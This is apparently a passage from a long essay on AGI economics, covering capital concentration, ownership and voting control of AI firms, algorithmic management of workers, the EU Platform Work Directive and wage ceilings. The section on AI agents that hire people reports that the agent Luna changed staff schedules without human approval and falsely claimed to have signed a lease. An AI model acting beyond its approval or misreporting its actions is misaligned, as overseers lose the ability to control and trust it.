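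A large enough gap in returns would concentrate ownership quickly. Suppose an owner has 1% of all wealth, and its capital grows by 30% a year while everyone else's grows by 10%. Each year, the owner's wealth relative to everyone else's is multiplied by 1.30/1.10, or about 1.18. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so it has to grow 99-fold before the owner has half:

years = ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.10) ≈ 27

If the owner's capital grows by 100% a year instead of 30%, it reaches half in under 8 years.

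This calculation assumes that the owner reinvests everything, pays no tax and keeps finding equally good investments as it grows. If taxes and spending took half of the 30% return, the owner would need 103 years to reach half of the economy. Returns would probably fall too, since an investor who owns a third of the economy can't put all its money into a few exceptional companies. If the owner's capital grew 12% a year and everyone else's grew 10%, reaching half would take about 255 years. The owner's share depends far more on the gap between these two rates than on how fast the economy grows, so if everyone's capital doubled every year, nobody's share would change.

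Trammell and Patel argue that a talent for investing would stop mattering once everyone could buy the same AI advice, but that willingness to take risks would still matter. Suppose an investment is equally likely to make £2 or lose £1 for each £1 staked. An investor who stakes a quarter of her money each time gains 12.5% over one win and one loss (1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125). Someone who stakes half ends up where he started, and someone who stakes everything loses it all the first time the investment fails. Staking a quarter makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, according to a formula called the Kelly rule. If people save at the same rate and have the same opportunities, those who invest roughly this way almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

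In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell also argued that people who never feel they have enough capital will save the most and so will own most of it in the long run. Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, who was interviewed with him, replied that if most people had all the capital they wanted, returns would fall and the rich would have less reason to keep investing.

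### The economists' replies

Most of the economists who answered Trammell and Patel accepted that capital's share of income could rise. Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputed that it would approach 100%, arguing that it could climb from 30% to 70% and stop there. It would approach 100% only if AI and robots were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital grew without limit relative to labour.

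Capital can accumulate without limit only if each new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value plus the return savers demand. Albrecht points out that fast progress makes this harder. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better hardware keeps appearing, and savers want 3%, a new machine must earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Returns might not stay that high, especially if land or energy ran short.

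This is a good reason to doubt that wages would shrink to nothing as a share of income, but ownership could still concentrate. If capital's share stopped rising at 70% of income and one owner's capital kept outgrowing everyone else's, that owner would eventually receive most of the 70%. Workers could slow this by saving part of their wages, which would add to everyone else's capital.

Other critics questioned the essay's assumptions. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several unstated ones, including that people will remain the main owners of capital and that the law will protect property on any scale. He endorses a reply by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects AIs to end up owning the capital. Kulveit argues that rapid change will create new kinds of assets, that AIs will understand them better than people do, and that people's share will therefore fall towards zero. If the law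 let AIs own property, the investor in the share calculation whose capital grows by 30% a year could be an AI.

### One conglomerate, chosen by luck

The essay *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate* supposes that everyone with money gets the same powerful AI on the same day and tells it to earn the highest possible return. In this scenario, there are thousands of good opportunities at first, and some agents happen to choose better ones than others. As the best markets fill up, they become almost impossible to enter. Agents that did well early use their profits to move into the next-best markets or merge with the companies already there. Since an agent can copy itself, no company becomes too large to manage, and the fastest-growing one eventually owns everything worth owning. How rich each of its shareholders is depends on how lucky their agent was at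 the start.

One weakness is that a lucky start gives an investor a larger share but doesn't make that share keep growing. If one agent triples its money in the first week and all agents earn 10% a year afterwards, its owner stays three times as rich as the others. One company can absorb the rest only if being large keeps its returns higher. The essay assumes that size doesn't make companies inefficient, but the company also needs an advantage from size. Whether AI would provide one depends on the coordination threshold.

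Investors can also protect themselves against bad luck by spreading their money. If there are 1,000 ventures worth £1 million each and a saver puts £1,000 into every one, she owns 0.1% of the total. If 999 ventures then fail and the last grows to £10 billion, her stake is worth £10 million, which is still 0.1%. The essay is right that agents who spread their investments will probably not earn the fastest returns, but they don't need to in order to keep their share. Early luck decides who owns the conglomerate only if most people bet on a few ventures or can't buy into the best ones. The essay accepts that leading AI developers would have the technology before anyone else, and this head start could shut out ordinary savers more effectively than luck.

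Mergers don't concentrate ownership either. If a company worth £30 billion buys one worth £10 billion and pays in its own shares at a fair price, its original shareholders own 75% of the combined company, the same share of the two companies' total value as they owned before the deal. An economy could therefore merge into a single firm without anyone becoming richer relative to anyone else.

### Who owns and who decides

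A firm with a billion equal shareholders could still leave almost all of them without influence. One reply to the conglomerate essay argued that large shareholders could use the firm to change laws or exploit everyone else, and that small shareholders would probably lose what they had. The rules attached to shares can also make control even more concentrated than wealth.

Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They also hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says carries no claim on profits. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so four people can decide most questions put to shareholders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder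 LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Keeping the pledge would leave them with about 2% of the company but would not reduce the special share's votes.

The founders don't have full control of Anthropic. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects four of its seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The founders' share can also expire, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If the group that holds it includes fewer than three founders for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins. The share then disappears, but the trust would still choose most of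 the board.

In a company without a controlling group, someone with a few hundred shares has little reason to study the accounts, so managers and large funds make most of the decisions. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the votes in the large US companies of the S&P 500 index. An unhappy shareholder can at least sell and buy into a better-run rival, and a badly run company may attract a takeover bid. Shareholders in a dominant firm would have few rivals to buy into, and there might be no outsider rich enough to make a bid.

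If a state owned the firm, citizens could influence it only through their government. State ownership wouldn't necessarily mean central planning. Trammell and Patel describe an economy in which the state owns all the capital and AI entrepreneurs use it to run competing firms.

Owners could also lose control while keeping all their shares, because managers know things that directors don't. If AI managers wrote the reports and made thousands of decisions an hour, a board could have the legal power to replace them but be unable to tell when it should. Boards now check on managers by hiring outside auditors and comparing the company's results with its competitors'. A dominant firm would have few competitors to compare it with, and its auditors might have to use the firm's own AI.

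### Cash, shares and off-switches

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals for sharing AI's gains by how much control over capital they give citizens. Private charity gives them none. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, gives them very little. Citizens can spend the money as they like, but they can influence the companies that generate it only by electing governments that tax and regulate those companies. Imas told Patel that he worries about people depending on a cheque from whoever holds office, because they could no longer support themselves by working. Trammell and Ho answer that rich countries already support many people whose labour employers don't value highly, including the elderly and the disabled. But most voters in those countries work or expect to retire on such payments themselves, so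 the precedent may not hold once most work has ended.

A public wealth fund would give the government shares in companies in addition to its tax revenue. The fund would receive dividends wherever a company moved, while a tax authority can't rely on collecting taxes from a company that leaves. It could also vote at shareholder meetings. Alaska's fund already pays dividends to residents, while Norway's pays for public services. But officials would cast the votes, so a government that ignored its citizens would also control their shares. A fund also wouldn't necessarily control the companies it invested in. Even if it bought every ordinary voting share in Anthropic, including the founders', it would have only 49.9% of the votes, and the founders could outvote it with their special share.

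Universal basic capital would give the shares to citizens themselves. A new government would find it harder to take back property than to cancel a payment. But the government would have to choose which shares to hand out, and Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic failed and an unknown robotics company took over its business. A fund that tracked the whole stock market would reduce that risk, though it would still miss private companies. The sums could also be small at first. If the US government bought a tenth of Anthropic at its first-day closing value of about $1.75 trillion and divided the shares equally, each American would get about $515 in shares, which would pay about $26 a year at a 5% yield.

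People could also sell their shares, and they would then lose both the income and the votes. The government could forbid sales, but then people couldn't sell their shares to raise money in an emergency. Trammell thinks the government should buy the shares with money from a broad tax instead of seizing shares in one well-known company.

Trammell and Ho add a deliberately extreme version, in which citizens own particular machines and can switch them off, giving them something like the power of striking workers. Trammell and Ho acknowledge immense risks if a government did this badly, since a hacker or a small group could shut down power stations. Citizens would also lose their leverage if the firm could build replacement machines that nobody else could switch off.

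### An AI company open to the world's investors

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI and let people and governments around the world buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or impose punitive taxes. Bostrom hopes that powerful people and rival countries would have a financial reason to protect the arrangement. In the version with a single company, the host government could hold back the company's competitors and set aside competition law, so the plan would deliberately create a dominant AI developer.

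Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything, to compare his open investment model with a project owned by the US government. If Americans, 4.2% of the world's population, shared the national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Open investment is slightly more equal by this measure, but the measure doesn't show who gains. A poor American would have a full stake in the national project and almost none in the open company, while a poor Nigerian would have next to nothing in either. Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

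Bostrom's plan also allows different classes of share, which could let a very small group control the company. In his example, a Class A share carries one vote and a Class C share carries 1,000. If a company issued a million Class A shares and 1,001 Class C shares, the Class C holders would have a majority of the votes but only 0.1% of the profits. Investors would also have to trust the host government's promise. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries to make seizure harder, but that could also make it harder for the government to restrain the company.

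### Taxing the owners

Most of these schemes need tax revenue, and much of today's revenue comes from taxing work. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment supplied about 67% of US government revenue in 2024, and notes that Amodei has suggested a special tax on AI companies. Trammell and Patel would go further and tax capital worldwide, at higher rates for larger fortunes. Such a tax could stop ownership from concentrating. In the earlier calculation, taking two thirds of the fast-growing owner's 30% return would leave it with 10%, the same as everyone else. If the return were 100%, the tax would have to take nine tenths to leave the same 10%.

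One country could not easily do this alone. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money into the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that at a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At a return of 100%, this would take no more than a year. Automated factories could also move to places with few skilled workers, and a country that attracted enough factories might grow too powerful for the others to punish.

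Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax, a 50% tax means that a new machine has to earn 8%, so nobody builds the ones that would have earned 6%. Workers then have fewer machines, so they produce and earn less. Dorrell cites a study by researchers at the International Monetary Fund in which a 15% tax on capital income in Britain cost households more than twice what it raised, although many households ended up better off. Albrecht's objection is most serious while most people still live on wages. If wages had almost disappeared, they would have little further to fall, but slower investment would still leave less to share out.

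Owners can't escape a tax on land and minerals by moving these resources abroad or producing less land. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so the tax can't raise more than that.

Several economists prefer a tax on consumption. Basil Halperin, whom Albrecht cites, named it as an alternative, and Tom Holden argued that differences in what people consume matter more than differences in what they own. In notes added to their essay, Trammell and Patel accept that a consumption tax could equalise how much people can spend. A flat tax with the revenue shared equally among everyone wouldn't discourage saving. But an owner would pay nothing while reinvesting everything, and could keep buying companies.

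## Micromanagement and the loss of human agency

Owning part of a dominant firm would give people an income but little control over their working day. In the 1980s the American cookie chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used ordinary computers to direct its shops' work closely from head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how a central system used live forecasts of customer traffic to determine when each shop should mix dough and bake, which varieties it should emphasise, whether it should call in extra staff and even when it should hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder.

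She gave a different impression in the Los Angeles Times' *Mrs. Fields Shares a Recipe*, saying that success depended on people because so much of the daily work in the shops involved "judgment calls". Both accounts may be accurate, since a program that can time a tray of cookies still can't calm an angry customer. The company later began franchising, in about 1991, which usually gives local owners more control, and in 1993 it agreed to give its lenders nearly 80% of the company in return for $46 million of loan relief, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). It had also expanded very quickly, so its decline isn't good evidence against central control.

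Walmart centralised a narrower set of decisions. In 1991 it launched a system that automatically generated each store's orders for new stock but did not control how staff spent each minute.

### Why cheap instructions multiply

Head offices used to leave small decisions to local staff because making them centrally cost too much. Suppose timing the next tray of cookies well saves £2 of waste. A regional manager who studied the shop's sales and phoned with advice would use £5 of her time, so she leaves the timing to the baker. If software can do the same job for a penny, the instruction is worth sending. A chain with 500 shops and 40 such decisions a day in each would save almost £40,000 a day. Instructions that save only 5p also become worthwhile, so the firm gives more instructions, about smaller and smaller decisions.

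The firm must also be able to check that workers follow its instructions, and tills, cameras and handheld scanners have made that cheap too. But an instruction only helps if it is better than what the worker would have done anyway. If the baker can see a school party crossing the road and the software can't, the firm loses money by having the baker follow the software, even if the software's advice is free.

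Patel describes an extreme case of this in *What fully automated firms will look like*. His copied AI chief executive could review every change to the company's software and answer every customer's message, if it had enough chips to run on. He expects "a level of micromanagement that makes founder mode look quaint", where founder mode is Silicon Valley's term for bosses involving themselves in everything. Most of the workers in his imagined company are AIs, which presumably wouldn't mind being micromanaged, but any people who still worked there would suffer the same harms.

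### What monitoring does to work

Software that directs people is already common. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a 2025 survey in which more than 6,000 middle managers in six countries reported which of 15 kinds of tool their firms used to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States 90% of firms used at least one, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The tools range from rota software to programs that assess the tone of a phone call, and many involve no AI, so these figures don't mean that software runs most workplaces. Still, more than three quarters of the American managers reported ten or more kinds of tool.

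Firms were more cautious about tools with serious consequences. In the four European countries, 69% used software to give instructions, but only 35% used it to evaluate people. Among managers who used the tools, 60% thought their own decisions had improved, partly because they had more autonomy. Nearly two thirds also saw at least one problem, most often that it was unclear who was responsible for a wrong decision. The survey didn't include the people they managed, who might have lost autonomy.

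Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined the results of 94 samples, covering about 23,000 people, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2022). They found practically no relationship between monitoring and performance, and a small increase in stress. These results are averages, so monitoring may still help a great deal in some jobs, but they give firms little reason to assume that more monitoring will improve performance.

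Micromanagement may not be profitable, partly because people hide what they know. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied a huge mobile phone factory in China, where workers had found faster ways to assemble phones but concealed them whenever managers were watching. When he put curtains around some of the production lines, their output rose by 10% to 15%. The workers had the kind of local knowledge Hayek described, and close observation made it harder for them to use it.

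Monitoring one part of a job can also make another part worse. From December 2017, US regulators required most long-distance lorry drivers to record their hours with an electronic device instead of on paper. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021) that more drivers kept to the limits on hours, but accidents didn't fall and unsafe driving, such as speeding, increased. Drivers were probably hurrying to finish before their permitted hours ran out.

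A faster pace of work can injure people. In December 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's warehouses, where software tracks how fast people work, recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. The staff also cited internal company studies that linked pace to injury. Amazon disputed the findings. The comparison with other warehouses also can't separate the effect of the software from that of Amazon's delivery targets.

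Delivery riders, who take nearly all their instructions from an app, report some of the worst conditions. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 riders in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. It also cites a German study in which riders had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year. Some workers elsewhere told Human Rights Watch that ratings and bonuses had pushed them to accept unsafe orders. Much of this hardship comes from low pay and self-employed status, which a company could impose without an app, but the app makes it practical to do so for thousands of riders at once.

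### AI agents that hire people

In all these cases people designed the system and set its targets. A few recent trials have given more of that work to an AI. In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend let a Claude model make the key decisions for a small shop, which failed to make a profit. After further work, Anthropic concluded that such agents still needed substantial human support, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

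The start-up Andon Labs went further in 2026 by letting an AI agent called Luna manage a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Axios's *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* describes a visit in April, when Luna was setting prices and dealing with suppliers while attendants greeted customers and restocked shelves. Luna also monitors the staff through security cameras.

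The agent, Luna, made mistakes with staff schedules, placed large orders that the shop didn't need and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, claims that the agent changed the staff's schedules without human approval and could technically fire them. There is reason for caution about this account, because Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, which only a person could do.

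Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). It has also opened a café where a lead agent hired a barista in much the same way. These trials show a division of labour in which software makes the business decisions and people do the physical work it can't. They involve only a handful of protected employees, so they reveal little about how AI managers would treat people in general.

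### Discretion, leaving and having a say

The cookie shop manager who follows a baking schedule has lost the freedom to decide how to do her job. Some people value that freedom for its own sake. It also gives them a reason to learn, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that people may invest less in their skills as decisions move to the centre. A manager who has only ever followed instructions may be unable to run the shop without them, which would lower *α*, the local autonomy parameter in their model.

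A micromanaged worker can still resign, and Hayek thought this mattered more than how pleasant any particular employer was. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that people in a competitive economy are free because they can turn to someone else when one person refuses them, but an authority that directed the whole economy would leave them nobody else to turn to. He quoted Leon Trotsky, the exiled Soviet leader, as saying that when the state is the only employer, "who does not obey shall not eat." Better computers might overcome Hayek's separate objection that a planner could never gather enough knowledge. But they would not resolve his objection to a single employer, and they would make it more pressing by making a single employer more practical.

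A person's outside option, meaning what she could live on if she refused the firm's terms, limits how badly the firm can treat her. Suppose a warehouse worker earns £100 a day and could earn £95 elsewhere. Her employer can speed up the work or put a camera over her bench, but she will leave once the job becomes more than about £5 a day worse for her. If her only alternative is a benefit of £30 a day, her employer can make the job about £70 a day worse before she leaves.

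Hayek wrote mainly about governments, but in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he described a private owner with similar power. People settle at an oasis expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. Then every spring but one dries up, and to survive they must do whatever its owner asks. A dominant firm that employed nobody could still have this power if it were the only supplier of food or electricity.

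Separate companies can also take away workers' option to leave if they share information. Marshall Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks, imagined this in his story *Manna* (2003). Software at a fast-food restaurant tells workers through headsets what to do next, down to each step of cleaning the toilets. Other chains, which remain separately owned, adopt the software. Their systems exchange records, so a worker who loses one job finds that nobody else will hire him.

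The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks the freedom to leave is not enough even when there are many employers. In *Private Government* (2017), she describes a company as a kind of government because it gives orders and punishes disobedience, and calls it private because the people it governs have no say in it. She answers the objection that workers can quit by pointing out that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. She would give workers a voice in how firms are run, for example through German-style codetermination, in which employees elect some of a company's directors.

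The economist Tyler Cowen objected, in a reply published with Anderson's book, that employers have to compete for staff and so mostly offer tolerable conditions. His objection has some force today, especially for workers with scarce skills, but it depends on workers having other employers to choose from. It would no longer answer Anderson's argument if a dominant firm directed most production.

Such a firm would also make decisions that nobody now makes alone. Residents of a town with three bakeries influence what the bakeries sell by choosing between them, but if one plan covered every bakery in the country, a resident who wanted a different loaf would have to persuade whoever writes the plan. Voters could try to influence the firm through the government, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a concentrated firm would have more to spend on lobbying. If the firm's AI also chose what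 people read about public affairs, the firm could influence voters too.

### Power that nobody uses badly

Even if the firm treated everyone well, people could still be unfree by the definition in Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody else has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will, without having to consider her interests. He gives the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master allows it, and he has good reason to keep the master happy. A law can restrict people without dominating them if they control the government that makes it.

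The philosopher Matthew Kramer disagrees. In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), he imagines a gentle giant who could subdue all his neighbours but prefers to live quietly by himself. Kramer argues that the neighbours lose almost no freedom if there is almost no chance that the giant will ever interfere. On this view, a reliably kind AI manager might threaten freedom less than a moody human manager with limited power.

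The two views differ less than they seem to when applied to a dominant firm, because the chance of interference would rarely stay negligible. A new owner or chief executive could change every AI manager's instructions overnight, so a promise of good treatment that the firm could withdraw at will wouldn't satisfy either philosopher for long. People would be safer if they had some recourse, such as appealing to a court that the firm didn't control or moving to a rival.

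### What European law requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, writes some checks of this kind into law for people who find work through apps. It starts with employment status. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission has estimated that about one in five of the EU's 43 million platform workers are wrongly classified as self-employed.

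Other provisions deal with the software itself:

- A human being must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day it takes effect.
- If a worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, it must correct it or pay compensation.
- Platforms may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, to collect data on them while they are off duty, or to predict whether they will join a union.
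- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing these systems. If a platform has more than 250 workers in a country, it must pay for an expert to advise them.
- Workers can take their ratings with them to another platform.

These rules address all the losses described earlier, though unevenly. Portable ratings make it easier to leave, but only if there is another platform to join. Consultation lets workers give their views but not veto decisions. Workers' discretion gets the least protection, since software may still assign each job, set its price and time it, as long as it doesn't put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health.

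Human review can also become a formality. A reviewer who had to approve 500 account closures in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring enough trained staff to oversee the systems, who must have the authority to override them and be protected from dismissal for doing so. But it applies only to platforms that organise work at a customer's request, at least partly online, so it probably wouldn't cover a cookie shop whose staff followed a computer's baking schedule.

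Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the 2 December 2026 deadline for member states, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Human Rights Watch found that eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November.

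Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes the researcher Silvia Rainone, who did not find the delays especially dramatic in countries with elections, such as Denmark and Spain. She worried more that the Czech Republic would use the new law to weaken protection for other workers. The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays over a different directive. If governments are this slow to regulate delivery apps, they might find it much harder to regulate a firm that supplied most of their tax revenue.

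### From direction to exclusion

People don't always want to make their own decisions. Most drivers follow a satnav because it has information about traffic they can't see, and a new baker may welcome a schedule that spares her the blame for burnt cookies. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents. An AI tool suggested replies, which the agents were free to ignore. With the tool, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, novices gained most, and newer staff became less likely to quit.

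The important difference between this tool and the headset in *Manna* is that an agent could ignore the tool's suggestions and write her own reply. AI can also widen people's choices outside a company, for example by helping a cook run her own restaurant, as Goldfarb hopes. Whether it does depends partly on who controls the tool. A firm could start by offering advice, then turn it into orders by scoring workers on how often they follow it, with little change to the software.

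A firm that needed no human labour would have little reason to give people detailed orders. In Patel's fully automated company, the chief executive's copies direct other AIs. One reader objected that people would be excluded, since such a world "does not have a place for most humans". People are therefore likely to be directed most closely before full automation, when AI plans better than they do but robots can't yet stack shelves as cheaply. *Manna* follows this sequence, with restaurants directing their staff until robots can do the work and then dismissing them. The unemployed end up in bare government housing, looked after by robots.

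If that happened, discretion at work would stop mattering because there would be no work. The other losses would remain. Someone who depended on the firm for food and housing couldn't easily refuse its terms. The firm might also want to control where people went, or whether they protested, even if it had no use for their labour, and cheap monitoring would make this easy. Some people might have more free time and fewer instructions than any worker today, and still have no influence over the decisions that most affected them.

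Even closely managed workers can put pressure on a company by striking, and exclusion would take that power away too. Delivery riders can log off together at dinner time, and the directive helps them organise by protecting their right to contact each other privately. A strike works because the company loses money until people return. A firm that could run without workers would lose nothing, so any say they had in its decisions would have to come from somewhere other than their work.

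## Whether the firm would still employ people

A firm that could run without workers might still profit from hiring some, even if its AI did every job better. The reason is comparative advantage. Whoever gives up the least other output to make a good has a comparative advantage in it, even if they are worse at making everything.

Suppose an AI copy can make 100 units of product A or 10 units of product B in an hour, while a person can make 1 unit of A or half a unit of B. To make one unit of B, the copy gives up 10 units of A, while the person gives up only 2. The firm therefore gains more if the person makes B. Her half unit per hour saves the copy three minutes, enough to make 5 more units of A. If she made A instead, the firm would gain only 1 unit.

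Those three minutes also limit her pay. If the firm can run another copy for $1 an hour, the half unit of B she makes in an hour would cost it 5 cents to produce, so it won't pay her more than 5 cents an hour. She would earn at most 40 cents in an eight-hour day. Comparative advantage means that trade between them can be worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee her a wage she could live on.

### What sets the ceiling on wages

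Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out this ceiling for a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in 2025, assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work and that the supply of compute keeps growing. In the long run, a person's wage then obeys:

wage ≤ *A* × CEU

*A* is the output that one more unit of compute would add. CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the compute it would take to replace her in whichever of her tasks needs the most. In the example, replacing her takes three minutes of a copy's time if she makes B and 36 seconds if she makes A. CEU uses the longer time, which costs 5 cents at $1 an hour.

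The ceiling is high if compute is scarce or the work needs a lot of it. If the firm had no spare copies and an hour of a copy's time was worth $1,000 in other uses, the same person could earn up to $50 an hour. For physical work, Restrepo counts energy along with compute, and the cost of the machines also matters. If a robot that stacks shelves as fast as a person costs $20 an hour, a shelf-stacker could earn nearly $20 an hour however cheap software became. Better algorithms lower the ceiling. If a new model made 100 units of either product an hour at the same hourly cost, the person's ceiling would fall from 5 cents to 1 cent. She would then do better to switch to making A.

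Restrepo expects AI to take on all bottleneck work, which is work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing food and energy. People might do some of it alongside AI. Other work, perhaps hospitality or crafts, could stay entirely human because the economy can grow without more of it. But firms would leave it to people only because workers were so plentiful, and their wages therefore so low, that automating it wasn't worthwhile.

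As compute grows, the share of income that goes to wages approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all computers together could eventually do 10⁵⁴. At the lower estimate for a brain, eight billion brains do about 10²⁶, far more than the 10²¹ he gives for existing computers. If compute doubled every year, it would pass 10²⁶ in about 17 years. AI could match the brains' work sooner if it needed less computation than they do.

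A falling share doesn't have to mean lower pay. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI automated any work, since some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In the earlier example, if competition forced firms to sell at cost, A would sell for 1 cent and B for 10 cents. The person's 5 cents would buy either half a unit of B, as much as she could make alone, or 5 units of A, five times as much as she could make alone.

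This argument fails if the people in the zone need something that the AI economy also needs. Wheat takes land, for example, and if data centre owners outbid farmers for it, bread could become more expensive while most other things became cheaper. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* considers it highly plausible that wages will eventually fall below what people need to survive, because investment can't create more land or energy. Restrepo replies that AI would help to expand the supply of both, and that people own land as well as labour, though the second point helps only those who own land. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that workers might still be worse off than in today's partly automated economy, since wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs.

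### The case for lasting jobs

Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that scarce compute could keep human work well paid. Suppose an hour of some amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. The AI doctor produces five times as much value as the human, but using the compute for medicine means giving up $2,000 of engineering. So the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient.

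The human doctor's pay is protected only while nobody can add compute cheaply. If the same amount of extra compute cost $300 an hour, it would be worth buying some to practise medicine too. The human doctor does a fifth as much work in an hour as that compute, so they could then charge no more than $60 an hour.

Smith answers that cheaper compute wouldn't matter, because more AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI. He imagines rich people paying $300 for a haircut. But in Restrepo's model, an extra unit of compute eventually adds a constant amount of output, so wages stop rising even though the economy keeps growing. A hairdresser could charge $300 only while an equally appealing machine haircut cost at least that much.

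Smith accepts that comparative advantage didn't save horses, which had to compete with motor vehicles for urban land and human attention. He thinks the rising cost of chip factories may limit AI more than energy does. He has since argued for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

Automation may also remain too expensive for some jobs. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people to do them would stay cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But a dominant firm might automate such tasks sooner, because it could spread the cost of one system over every workplace.

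There may also always be harder work that AI can't yet do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this possibility and finds that wages may rise forever if there is no limit to how complex tasks can be. But if people can only do tasks up to a certain complexity and AI learns to do all of those, wages collapse. AGI would bring the economy close to this second case.

Cheap compute doesn't threaten work that customers value because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since a faster machine would not replace a human runner. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds entertainment and companionship but warns that nothing guarantees enough of these jobs, or that they will pay well. People still keep horses for fun, but there are far fewer horses than before the car. Restrepo doubts that the human touch protects many jobs, and asks whether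 a patient would insist on a human therapist if a team of superhuman ones were available at any hour. If most people had little income, the number of such jobs would also depend on what a few rich owners liked.

A law can protect jobs by reserving some work for people. The EU's Platform Work Directive, for example, requires a person to make any decision to close a worker's account. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model a broader restriction, under which AI may advise people but not do the work. In their model, the least knowledgeable workers gain most, because AI helps them with hard problems without competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable workers do worse than they would with unrestricted AI, which could do routine work for them, and total output is lower. A dominant firm would bear much of that loss, so it would have a strong reason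 to lobby against such a law. It could also comply by hiring a few people to approve whatever its AI proposed.

### Wages and jobs in an economy of fourteen people

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg use an example to show how far wages can fall before anyone loses a job. The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse. Coordinators are weak at both but help others work together. A firm's weaker skill limits its output, so a coder working alone has a combined skill of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has 5. An AI copy costs 1, in the same units as wages, and a person who doesn't work gets 0.25.

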